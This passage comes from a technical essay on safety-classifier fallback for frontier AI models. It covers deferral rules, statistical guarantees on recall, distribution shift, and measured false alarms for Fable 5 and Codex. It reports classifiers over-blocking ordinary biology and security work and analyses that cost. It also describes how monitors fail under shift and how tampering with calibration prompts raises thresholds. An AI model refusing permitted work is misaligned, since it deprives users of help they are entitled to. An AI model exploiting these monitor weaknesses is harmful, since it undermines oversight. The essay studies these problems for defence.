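The same reasoning improves the cost rule for fallback. The rule used one value each for S, W and D, but all three can vary, so the provider should estimate them separately for each request. Suppose two requests each have a 1% chance of being harmful, with S at 12,000 and D at 1. One asks for a working exploit that the fallback model couldn't write, so W is zero. Switching it to the fallback model prevents an expected harm of 120 (1% of 12,000) for an expected loss of 0.99 (99% of 1), which is clearly worthwhile. The other asks for a flaw that the fallback model could find almost as well, with W at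 11,950. Switching it prevents an expected harm of only 0.5 (1% of 50), which is less than the 0.99 lost, so the strong model should answer. No threshold on p can separate these two requests, because p is the same for both. The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find were probably of the second kind, since Opus 4.8 found them too.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. They also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on one. A simple classifier trained on both groups may do badly on both, but one trained together with the deferral rule can leave that group to the expert and learn the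 other.

This part of the theory is less useful for fallback, because a provider usually has both models already and nobody would train a general-purpose model to suit one safety switch. The provider can only improve the rule that chooses between the models.

### Model cascades

Research on model cascades starts from the same position, with finished models and only the rule left to learn. A cascade tries a cheap model first and calls a more expensive one if the first is unsure. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that the best rule depends on both models. The system should defer when

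P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of calling the second model. Most cascades look only at the first model's confidence. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time on poems and 70% of the time on contracts, while the second is right 55% of the time on poems and 95% on contracts. A rule based on the first model's confidence sends the poems on first, which makes the answers worse. It should have sent the contracts, where the second model adds 25 percentage points.

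Jitkrittum and colleagues find that the first model's confidence alone is enough to decide which cases to pass to the second model if the second model's expected advantage grows as that confidence falls. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on all cases. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, when many labels are wrong, or when the cases in use differ from those in training. In those three situations, they get significantly better results by training a small additional model to predict how much the second model would improve on the first.

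A fallback provider that thresholds only the harm score is in effect using a confidence-only rule. This works well if S − W and D are about the same for every request, but the difference between two models can vary a lot even within one domain. For example, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5.1 at finding flaws but not at building exploits. If Opus 5 were the fallback model for cybersecurity, switching exploit requests to it would prevent much more harm than switching requests to find flaws. Anthropic accounts for part of this variation by choosing a different fallback model for each domain, but within a domain its published design uses misuse scores and no estimate of uplift.

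Jitkrittum and colleagues judge a cascade by plotting the whole system's error rate against the share of cases it defers, which they call a deferral curve. Each row of the table of remaining harm gives three points on the equivalent curve for fallback. The fallback curve seems a better basis for choosing a threshold than the risk-coverage curve, because it falls only when switching prevents harm. A second curve would cover the remaining downside, the loss of quality for benign users.

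Labelled requests aren't enough to draw these curves. The provider would also have to run both models on a sample of requests and have experts grade how much each answer would help an attacker and how much worse the fallback model's answer is for an honest user. Hu describes a less demanding version for content moderation, in which Bachar and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide when to pass an item to a human reviewer, based on the moderator's confidence and how serious mistakes would be.

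Grades also go out of date when the provider replaces either model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 within two months of launch, which would have changed W and D for every flagged biology request. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the theory to experts that change over time, but a provider would still need new grades to measure the effect of a replacement.

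## Showing that a threshold holds on limited test data

In the running example, threshold B has a recall of 95% by assumption. A real provider has to estimate recall from a limited set of harmful test requests, and chance can make that estimate too high.

### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a provider wants to claim that its classifier catches at least 99% of harmful requests. It tests the classifier on n harmful requests, and the classifier catches them all. If the true recall were exactly 99%, the probability of this result would be

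0.99ⁿ

If a classifier has 99% recall, the chance that it catches every one of 100 requests it should flag is 37%, so a test of that size with no misses is weak evidence. The chance first falls below 5% at 299 requests. A provider that sees no misses in 299 requests can therefore claim at least 99% recall with 95% confidence, because a classifier with lower recall would pass less than 5% of the time.

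If the provider allows one miss, it adds the probability of exactly one miss, n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of no misses. The total falls below 5% at 473 requests. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

| Misses allowed | Cases needed for 95% recall | For 99% recall | For 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

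The provider has to choose the row before the test. If it starts with 299 cases and adds more whenever it finds a miss, it gives a bad classifier several chances to pass.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. The largest one it reviewed had 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result would show only that the failure rate is below 0.14%. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score for Fable 5.1's classifiers would support a claim of at least 94.2% recall if the test had 50 examples, and at least 99.94% if it had 5,000.

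Good classifiers can also fail small tests. A classifier with 99.5% recall would pass a 299-request test that allows no misses only 22% of the time. With 628 requests and two misses allowed, it would pass 39% of the time.

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose the 299 requests are really 30 requests, each reworded about ten times, and the classifier catches either all versions of a request or none. Catching all 299 then supports a recall of only about 90%. This is a risk when developers produce test cases by paraphrasing and translating a few originals.

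The calculation doesn't determine how high recall must be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate as a value judgement for a public authority to make. The number of test cases then follows from that rate.

### Tuning and testing on the same cases

In the Neyman–Pearson example, the provider chose the eleventh-lowest score among the 200 harmful requests as the threshold so that recall on them would be exactly the required 95%. On new requests, recall would average 94.5%, with a 58% chance of being below 95%.

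To be 95% confident of meeting the target, the developer should set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, which misses only four of the 200. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that researchers in Neyman–Pearson classification used ranked scores this way before anyone monitored language models.

Comparing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If 20 classifiers each have a recall just under 99%, each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

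The simplest remedy is to make every choice on one set of cases and then test the final choice once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of this that needs no further correction. A provider without enough cases for two sets can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and the provider needs 597 cases with no misses instead of 299.

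### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a similar correction in 2017 to guarantee a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the cases a system answers. Their algorithm needs m labelled cases, a target risk and a permitted probability of failure, δ. It works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, so that the system answers only the more confident half.
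3. Count the errors among the answered cases and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using the same binomial reasoning as above. The permitted failure probability for this bound is δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, move the threshold so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise, move it so that the system answers fewer.
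5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. The search tries about log₂ m thresholds.

On ImageNet, the search had about 25,000 labelled images, so it tried 15 thresholds. The chosen threshold guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, that the correct label would be missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time. The network answered 59% of the test images, and its error rate on those was 1.9%. Image recognition has advanced since then, but the algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

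Dividing δ by 15 may not be strict enough, because the data determine which 15 thresholds the search tests. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) instead divides by the total number of candidate thresholds. With 25,000 candidates, this would require about 77% more error-free cases to reach the same bound.

The bigger obstacle for fallback is that harmful requests are rare. To show that fewer than ten in a million of the strong model's answers go to harmful requests, someone would have to label about 300,000 answered requests and find no harmful ones. At threshold B, where the true rate is about five in a million, a sample of that size would contain no harmful requests only 22% of the time. A recall test is far more practical because it needs a few hundred harmful requests, which a provider can write or collect.

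### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) runs a separate hypothesis test for each candidate threshold. The hypothesis is that the risk at that threshold exceeds the limit, and the provider may use the threshold only if the test data give strong enough evidence against this hypothesis. The provider can then choose any threshold that passes, such as the one with the fewest false alarms. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

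To correct for multiple tests, the provider can use Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing. In fixed-sequence testing, the provider starts with the safest threshold, moves towards riskier ones and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, provided the provider chose the order in advance. With the 200 requests above, fixed-sequence testing on a fine grid of thresholds would put the threshold at roughly the fifth-lowest score. Bonferroni with 20 preset thresholds would allow only two misses at each.

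The method guarantees that the chosen threshold's true risk is within the limit for all but a small share δ of calibration samples. It can enforce several limits at once, such as one on misses and another on false alarms. It also works for risks that both rise and fall as the threshold moves, as selective risk did in the ten-request example.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the risk on average. For a recall target, their rule is to choose the highest threshold at which

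(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

With no misses, 99 cases are enough for a 1% limit on the average miss rate, compared with 299 before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the new request. Some calibration sets will therefore produce a threshold that is too high, and others will produce one that is lower than necessary. A provider that used 99 cases and set the threshold at their lowest score would have a 37% chance of a true recall below 99%, and a 14% chance of one below 98%.

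The next table compares the methods on the 200 harmful requests, with a target of 95% recall, assuming that the requests are a random sample of those the service will receive.

| Method | Threshold set at | Average true recall | Chance that true recall is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Eleventh-lowest score | 94.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | Tenth-lowest score | 95.0% | 45% |
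| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | About the fifth-lowest score | 97.5% | About 3% |

For fallback, a high-probability guarantee seems better than an average one. A provider that sets one threshold and keeps it for months relies on a single calibration set. If that set produces a bad threshold, the public gains nothing from the better thresholds that other sets would have produced. The high-probability guarantee requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. An average guarantee makes more sense for a provider that recalibrates often on fresh data, or for minor harms where good and bad periods can offset each other.

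Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never increases as the threshold becomes safer. Missed requests meet this condition, but selective risk doesn't. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that don't meet it.

### Uses in language-model safety filters

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applies Learn then Test to filters that have no score to threshold. Each filter is a general-purpose language model that reads an input and outputs only "block" or "allow", so the developer can adjust it only by rewriting its instructions. The researchers generated 20 versions of the instructions, tested each on held-out attacks with a Bonferroni correction, and kept the passing version that allowed the most benign inputs.

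The prompt injection tests covered 12 settings, combining two judge models, two datasets and limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks, with 90% confidence. Every version that passed also stayed within its limit on fresh test data, but in four settings none of the 20 versions passed. A second method, which rewrites the instructions in response to test results, found a passing version in all 12. To avoid overfitting, it gets only coarse information about the protected test cases and stops once it has used up a fixed allowance.

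A 10% limit on missed attacks is far looser than a provider would want for weapons, yet meeting it already meant blocking many benign inputs. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the setting the second method chose under the 10% limit missed 1% of attacks hidden in outside text but blocked 22% of benign inputs. Under the 30% limit, it missed 18% and blocked 11%. To certify a 1% limit with 20 candidates at the same confidence, Jawad and colleagues would have needed at least 528 attacks with no misses.

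*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) comes closer to fallback by using conformal risk control to decide when one model should hand over to a more cautious one. In its safety experiment, GPT-4.1 rated two existing replies to each prompt for helpfulness. If the ratings were far enough apart, its preferred reply was kept; otherwise a "guardian" chose the safer reply. Overman and Bayati calibrated the threshold on 500 prompts, tested it on another 500 and repeated this 30 times. The average excess harm stayed within all six limits they tried.

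That result shows the method can control a switch, but the task was easier than the one a provider faces. The guardian was a rule based on human severity labels, so it always chose the safer reply, whereas a real fallback model makes mistakes. Overman and Bayati also leave free-text answers to future work. *C-SafeGen* (2026) addresses generated text by checking each claim as the model writes it and using conformal methods to bound the risk of the finished output.

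### When live traffic differs from the test set

These guarantees all assume that future requests come from the same source as the calibration cases. More cases don't help if that is false.

**New topics and users.** In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was monitoring. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, but chance could explain rates only up to about 9%. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate close to 5% again but greatly reduced recall. On Llama 2, the average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57%.

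*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure for a filter on AI agents. The filter raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration cases for either of two models, which would ordinarily support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1.6%. When the task templates and source formats changed, the filter flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from the other.

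**Longer agent sessions.** *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold, so the false-alarm rate rises with sequence length. If steps were independent, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on 20-step calibration sessions would have a 9.6% rate on 200-step sessions. Recall can also change with length, as it did for the linear probe that missed almost every attack inside a very long input. The provider therefore needs to test whole sessions at the lengths people use.

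Replacing the strong model matters most for a probe, because a probe reads that model's activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their 1% false-alarm thresholds fixed while replacing the model the probes read. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058, so a provider that checked only how well the probe ranked inputs would have missed these changes.

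A provider would probably retrain its probe for a major new model, and the retrained probe would need a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which studies a classifier that decides when to offer users help, found that the threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across six candidate models. A more capable strong model also makes each miss more harmful, so the old recall target may be too low even if the classifier still meets it.

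Attackers don't draw their requests at random from the provider's test set, and Jawad and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

Conformal risk control has an adversarial version, in which the provider tests each harmful request in every disguise on a fixed list and counts a miss if any version gets through. The guarantee covers the worst disguise on the list, but an attacker may invent one that isn't on it.

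### Remedies and their limits

Testing each category and language separately can reveal weaknesses that a good overall result hides. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 2.1% of harmful prompts on one benchmark and 50.0% on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold on real users' prompts, but its recall on Llama 2 still ranged from 3.4% to 96.3% across kinds of attack.

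Each claim about recall needs its own test cases. If only ten of the 299 requests are in Arabic, catching all ten supports a claim of only 74% recall in Arabic. Testing each of ten categories in each of five languages to the 99% standard would take 14,950 cases. To be 95% confident that all 50 claims are true together, the provider would need 34,400 cases. Most providers will have to accept weaker claims for smaller groups and reserve the largest tests for the most serious harms.

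Results by category also let a provider adjust its recall estimate for a change in the mix of harmful requests, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. Suppose recall is 99% on exploit requests and 90% on malware requests. A test set with equal numbers of each gives 94.5%, but if 80% of live harmful requests concern malware, the expected recall is 91.8%. The live mix is hard to know because the provider doesn't see the requests that its classifier misses.

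Regular samples of live traffic are a good way to track false alarms, because benign requests are plentiful. Finding misses takes much more work. At threshold B, reviewers sampling at random would have to label about 200,000 requests to find one miss. Sampling only the requests that score between B and C would still take 10,000 labels per miss, and it would overlook the miss that scored below C, which may be the best disguised.

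A provider can run a new classifier in what is often called **shadow mode**, where it scores live requests while the old classifier still controls the switch. The provider can count how many requests the new one would flag and have people review those on which the two disagree, which helps it find false alarms before they affect users. But shadow mode doesn't show how users or attackers would react to the new classifier's switches. If the old classifier moves a session to the fallback model, the later messages may also differ from those the strong model would have received. And before a new strong model launches, the only available traffic is what people ask its predecessor.

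After a model update, Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels. The procedure doesn't measure recall, which requires harmful test cases.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With a 1% target and 1,000 stored prompts, about ten score above the threshold. If someone adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts account for the full 1% and push the threshold above nearly all other scores. In the experiments, the classifier then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

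A threshold needs an immediate retest after changes such as a new strong model, a retrained classifier or a revised scope. It also needs retesting on a schedule, because traffic drifts even when the provider changes nothing. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), thresholds set on early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate fired on 12% of later harmless weeks.

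Each test needs some fresh cases, because once developers have studied the misses and fixed them, those cases have become training data. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad classifier will pass at least once by chance. One with a recall just under 99% has a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12 monthly tests, so a single pass shouldn't cancel earlier failures.

Retesting may also show that no threshold is acceptable any more. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated changing traffic for a system that answers only when it is confident. A monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for change at 40 points. When the simulation turned 5% of the system's confident correct answers into errors, recalibrating on new labels restored 91.3% precision, but the system then answered only about half of its inputs. When it turned 10% into errors, no threshold passed in any run. A fallback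 provider with no passing threshold would have to build a better classifier. Until that was ready, it would have to send the whole category to the weaker model or accept a risk it could no longer bound.

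## Counting false alarms, their costs and ways to reduce them

A provider can read its fallback rate straight from its logs. To get a false-alarm rate, it also has to decide which of the switched requests were benign. If π is the share of harmful requests, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

fallback rate = π × r + (1 − π) × f

At threshold B in the running example, correct switches contribute about 0.01% to the fallback rate and false alarms about 1%, so nearly all fallbacks are false alarms. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallback in under 5% of sessions, also includes correct switches, but removing them would hardly change it if only one session in several thousand is malicious.

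Excluding correct switches lowers the false-alarm rate a lot if "correct" means that the request was within the classifier's scope. Suppose 4% of sessions fall back, and in three-quarters of those an honest user asked a dual-use question that the classifier should flag. The false-alarm rate is then about 1% if we count only out-of-scope requests, and about 4% if we count every flag on an honest user. Anthropic uses the term "false positives" inconsistently in its August post on biology. It defines them as flags on out-of-scope content, but also includes very low-risk requests in the safety margin, which it flags on purpose. A percentage cut in "false positives" is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider says which flags it counted.

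Fallback rates also depend on what people ask. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models, ran Fable 5 on ten tests before launch and recorded fallback on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's 5%, because the tests probably contain far more science than ordinary traffic.

### Grading sampled traffic

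The cheapest way to estimate false alarms is to grade a random sample of flagged requests. At threshold B, the imaginary service flags 10,094 requests. If graders find that 396 of 400 sampled requests are benign, the provider would estimate 9,993 false alarms, close to the true 9,999. A random sample of 400 requests from all traffic would contain only about four false alarms, so the estimate would be much less certain.

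This method needs stored traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because its private questions would have been stored.

Old flags can't show which other requests a new classifier would flag, so for Fable 5.1 Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, and Anthropic then compared how much of this work the safeguards of several newer models blocked.

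Grading errors distort the two estimates differently. Suppose a grader wrongly calls 5% of the benign flagged requests harmful and makes no other mistakes. It would report 595 correct switches instead of 95. The estimate of false alarms would be only 5% too low, but the classifier's precision would look six times as good as it is. A provider can correct for this if it has checked the grader against careful human labels. If the grader calls a share a of benign flags harmful and a share b of harmful flags benign, then

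true benign share = (reported benign share − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, the reported benign share is 94.1%, and dividing by 0.95 gives the true 99.1%.

With the second method, the larger danger is that harmful sessions are counted as benign. Suppose a sample has 8,000 purely defensive sessions and 2,000 others, and the classifier fires on 1% of the defensive sessions and 95% of the others. If the grader mislabels 5% of the others as defensive, 100 sessions are wrongly added to the benign set, and the classifier fires on 95 of them. The measured false-alarm rate is then 175 out of 8,100, or 2.2%, although the true rate is 1%.

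The opposite error is harder to notice. The grader and the classifier are both AI systems that apply the same company's policy, so both may mistake a defensive session for an attack. If the grader rejected half of the 80 defensive sessions that the classifier wrongly flagged, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%. The provider would need people to review some of the rejected sessions, because the result doesn't include them.

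Using traffic from older models has an advantage. People who kept triggering Fable 5's cyber classifiers in June may have stopped using it for security work, so a sample of its own traffic could understate the problem. But people may give a stronger model longer and harder tasks, which could trigger the classifier more often than anything in the older sample.

### Groups that an average hides

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, measured false alarms on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of academic exam questions. It ran each question separately through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%.

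| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The blocked items got an error message and no answer from a fallback model.

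The 36% is a poor guide to the rate across the whole service, because half of the questions came from the four subjects with blocks. Within those subjects, the rate was 72%. If 2% of a service's questions resembled the questions in those subjects and the classifier blocked nothing else, the overall rate would be 1.4%. The average can therefore stay under 5% even when a biology student loses the strong model almost completely.

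The test's headline finding is that the classifier blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions. With 15 questions in each group, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The high rate for school biology is more certain, since 15 blocks out of 15 support a true rate of at least 82%. It also matches Anthropic's decision to switch almost all biology requests to a weaker model at launch. Anthropic intended these blocks, so few of them would count as false alarms when judged by scope.

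The zero for computer security is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Vals AI, another evaluation company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests. However, the MMLU questions cover security concepts, and a classifier built to catch offensive tasks could reasonably allow them and still flag practical work.

### What users reported

Users began complaining that Fable 5's safeguards blocked practical security work as soon as the model came out. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, as SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to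 Fortune (2026).

Suiche's example is a false alarm by Anthropic's own standard, because Anthropic lists secure coding among the benign uses that its classifiers should not flag. Palmiotti's is less clear. Security news is also on that list, but an offensive researcher may well read posts that contain working exploit code, and the classifiers check web content as well as the user's question. Neither complaint includes a count of the requests that went through, so they show that false alarms happened on ordinary work but not how often.

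Reports continued through the summer. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that various users had seen benign requests trigger the safeguards, with some sessions stopping mid-task. Public complaints are a poor way to track a trend because more people will report false alarms if a provider makes its notices more visible, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

The Codex episode of February 2026 began without a visible notice. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a Pro subscriber reported that the model worked normally until the afternoon of 12 February, when it became slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had completed a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though they had already verified their identity with OpenAI. The log is much stronger evidence than an impression of lower quality because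 it shows which model responded, but it doesn't show why the switch happened.

Another user complained in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI was locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity". The post also quoted OpenAI's plan to notify users in every version of Codex when it rerouted them. Some of the mistaken flags apparently came from a bug, which OpenAI then fixed. Individual posts can't show what share of users the bug affected.

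Providers accept ordinary false alarms in exchange for higher recall, but a bug of this kind can be fixed without letting more harmful requests through. A provider that sees a sudden rise in fallbacks should therefore look for a fault before changing the threshold.

### What benchmarks show

Benchmarks have a known number of tasks, so they avoid the main weakness of complaints. But their scores depend heavily on what happens to flagged items.

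| Benchmark and model | How often the classifiers fired | Treatment of flagged items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | At least 38% of questions | Opus 4.8 answered | 93.18% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | The same | Counted as failures | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | About 35% of tasks | Opus 4.8 took over mid-task | 22.0% |
| FrontierBench v0.1, Fable 5 | 42% of API calls, in 26% of trials | Opus 4.8 took over | 33.7% |
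| FrontierBench v0.1, Opus 5 | 5% of API calls, in 4% of trials | Opus 4.8 took over | 44.4% |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with fallback and 94th without it, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI published both scores, which differ by 37.6 percentage points. Only questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly can account for the difference, which is why the table gives a minimum of 38%. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the damage again barely shows in the average.

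The GPQA result is good evidence that fallback is better than a refusal, but it only weakly supports the claim that users lose little from fallback, because exam questions that Opus 4.8 can answer are a poor guide to work that only the strong model can do.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, comes closer to that kind of work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5, which scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% on the whole set, so the switch itself probably caused much of the difference. The published figures don't quite fit together. A combined score of 22.0% would mean that Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of the tasks, but the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. They may have counted some partly affected tasks differently.

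The FrontierBench figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The benchmark has 74 hard tasks in science and engineering, including computational biology, computer-aided design and formal proofs, and Anthropic ran each one five times. Some of the biology may fall within Anthropic's scope, but a classifier ought to flag little else in these subjects. Fable 5's flagged calls made up 42% of all calls but occurred in only 26% of trials. Those trials must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the others, which suggests that long tasks are affected most.

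We can roughly estimate how much the flags lowered Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% alone. If the affected trials did no better than that, Fable 5 must have scored about 39% on the rest to reach its overall 33.7%, and the flags would have lowered its score by about five points. This estimate assumes that the affected tasks were of average difficulty, and it suggests that false alarms explain only part of Fable 5's deficit against Opus 5.

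The effect can be smaller. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 system card, says that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, an earlier benchmark by the same team. Fable 5 still finished only slightly behind Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards.

Less evidence is available for the period after 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with a classifier that flagged more routine coding. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* relays a report that Fable 5 scored about ten points lower on one set of benchmarks than it had in June. The largest fall was in observability, the work of monitoring running software. A drop is plausible, but the report is third-hand and omits how the testers scored flagged items.

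### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious downside of a false alarm is a worse answer. The benchmarks suggest that the loss ranges from almost nothing on an exam question to about a quarter of the success rate on a long task. Other downsides don't depend on how good the fallback model is.

An automated agent may not reach the fallback model. In the MMLU test, a flag appeared as a hard error, and according to the write-up, a single error of this kind can stop a parent session coordinating several agents. Someone then has to find the failure, reword the request or remove the file that triggered the flag, and run the task again. The chance of at least one interruption also grows with the number of requests, as in the earlier session calculations.

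Silent or poorly marked switches make users doubt every answer, including those from the strong model. The Codex user spent time on logs instead of the work, and evaluators using Claude Code had the same trouble. DeepLearning.AI's article adds that any score taken with the classifiers on can go out of date, since Anthropic can retune them at any time.

False alarms can also harm people who never used the model. If a defender can't get help with a security fix, everyone who runs the unpatched software stays exposed for longer. The earlier value of D left out this harm. With S − W at 12,000 and D at 1, threshold C was the best. Suppose one false alarm in 1,000 delays an important fix, and the delay does 5,000 units of harm. This adds an average of 5 units per false alarm, which raises D to 6. The ratio of S − W to D falls from 12,000 to 2,000, and B becomes the best threshold.

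The same applies to biology, where a false alarm that delays a treatment could do more harm than wasting a researcher's afternoon. A successful biological attack could do far more harm still, so this doesn't settle the argument in favour of fewer flags. But a provider that measures the harm of false alarms only by user annoyance will set its threshold too low.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

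Raising the threshold reduces false alarms immediately but increases misses. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without increasing misses. We can't tell from the fallback rate alone whether a provider has raised the threshold or improved the classifier, as the running example shows.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Fallbacks per million requests | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
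| Threshold B | 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 5 |
| Threshold raised to A | 80% | 0.1% | 1,080 | 20 |
| Better classifier | 95% | 0.15% | 1,595 | 5 |

Raising the threshold cuts fallbacks by 89%, and the better classifier cuts them by 84%. Users would notice almost the same improvement, but raising the threshold lets through four times as many harmful requests.

To separate the two effects, a provider can run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and set their thresholds for equal recall. Any remaining difference in false alarms then comes from the classifier. The provider can then use the improvement either to flag fewer people at the same recall or to catch more attacks with the same number of flags.

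For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 90%, this comparison takes about 430 harmful test requests per classifier if each classifier is tested on a separate set. Testing both on the same requests usually reduces the number.

### The August 2026 biology revision

When Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing across its products. People with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and healthcare professionals with clinical tasks gained the most. Virologists and toxicologists gained much less because their dual-use requests still go to Opus 5. The overall figure therefore overstates the change for these specialists and understates it for the other two groups.

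The figure counts fallbacks, not false alarms. If the new classifier misses nothing important that the old one caught, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. That is a high share, although Anthropic had said from the start that the launch version's trigger was too broad.

Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean a recall of 99% or 85%. The drop in fallbacks doesn't show which is closer, because harmful requests are so rare that missing several more would barely change the total.

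The classifier probably did improve, since Anthropic says it became better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. But Anthropic also says the boundary moved, so the classifier now allows many requests that used to fall within the safety margin. Some of the 85% therefore comes from accepting more risk or narrowing the scope, and the published figures don't show how much.

Unlike the launch version, the revised classifier also has to tell real homework from dangerous questions disguised as homework, so measuring its recall only on plainly worded requests would not be enough.

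When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This is probably the 85% reduction from August announced a second time, since the Fable 5.1 system card says that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If the two reductions were separate, they would together have removed almost 98% of the original fallbacks.

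### Fable 5.1 and defensive coding

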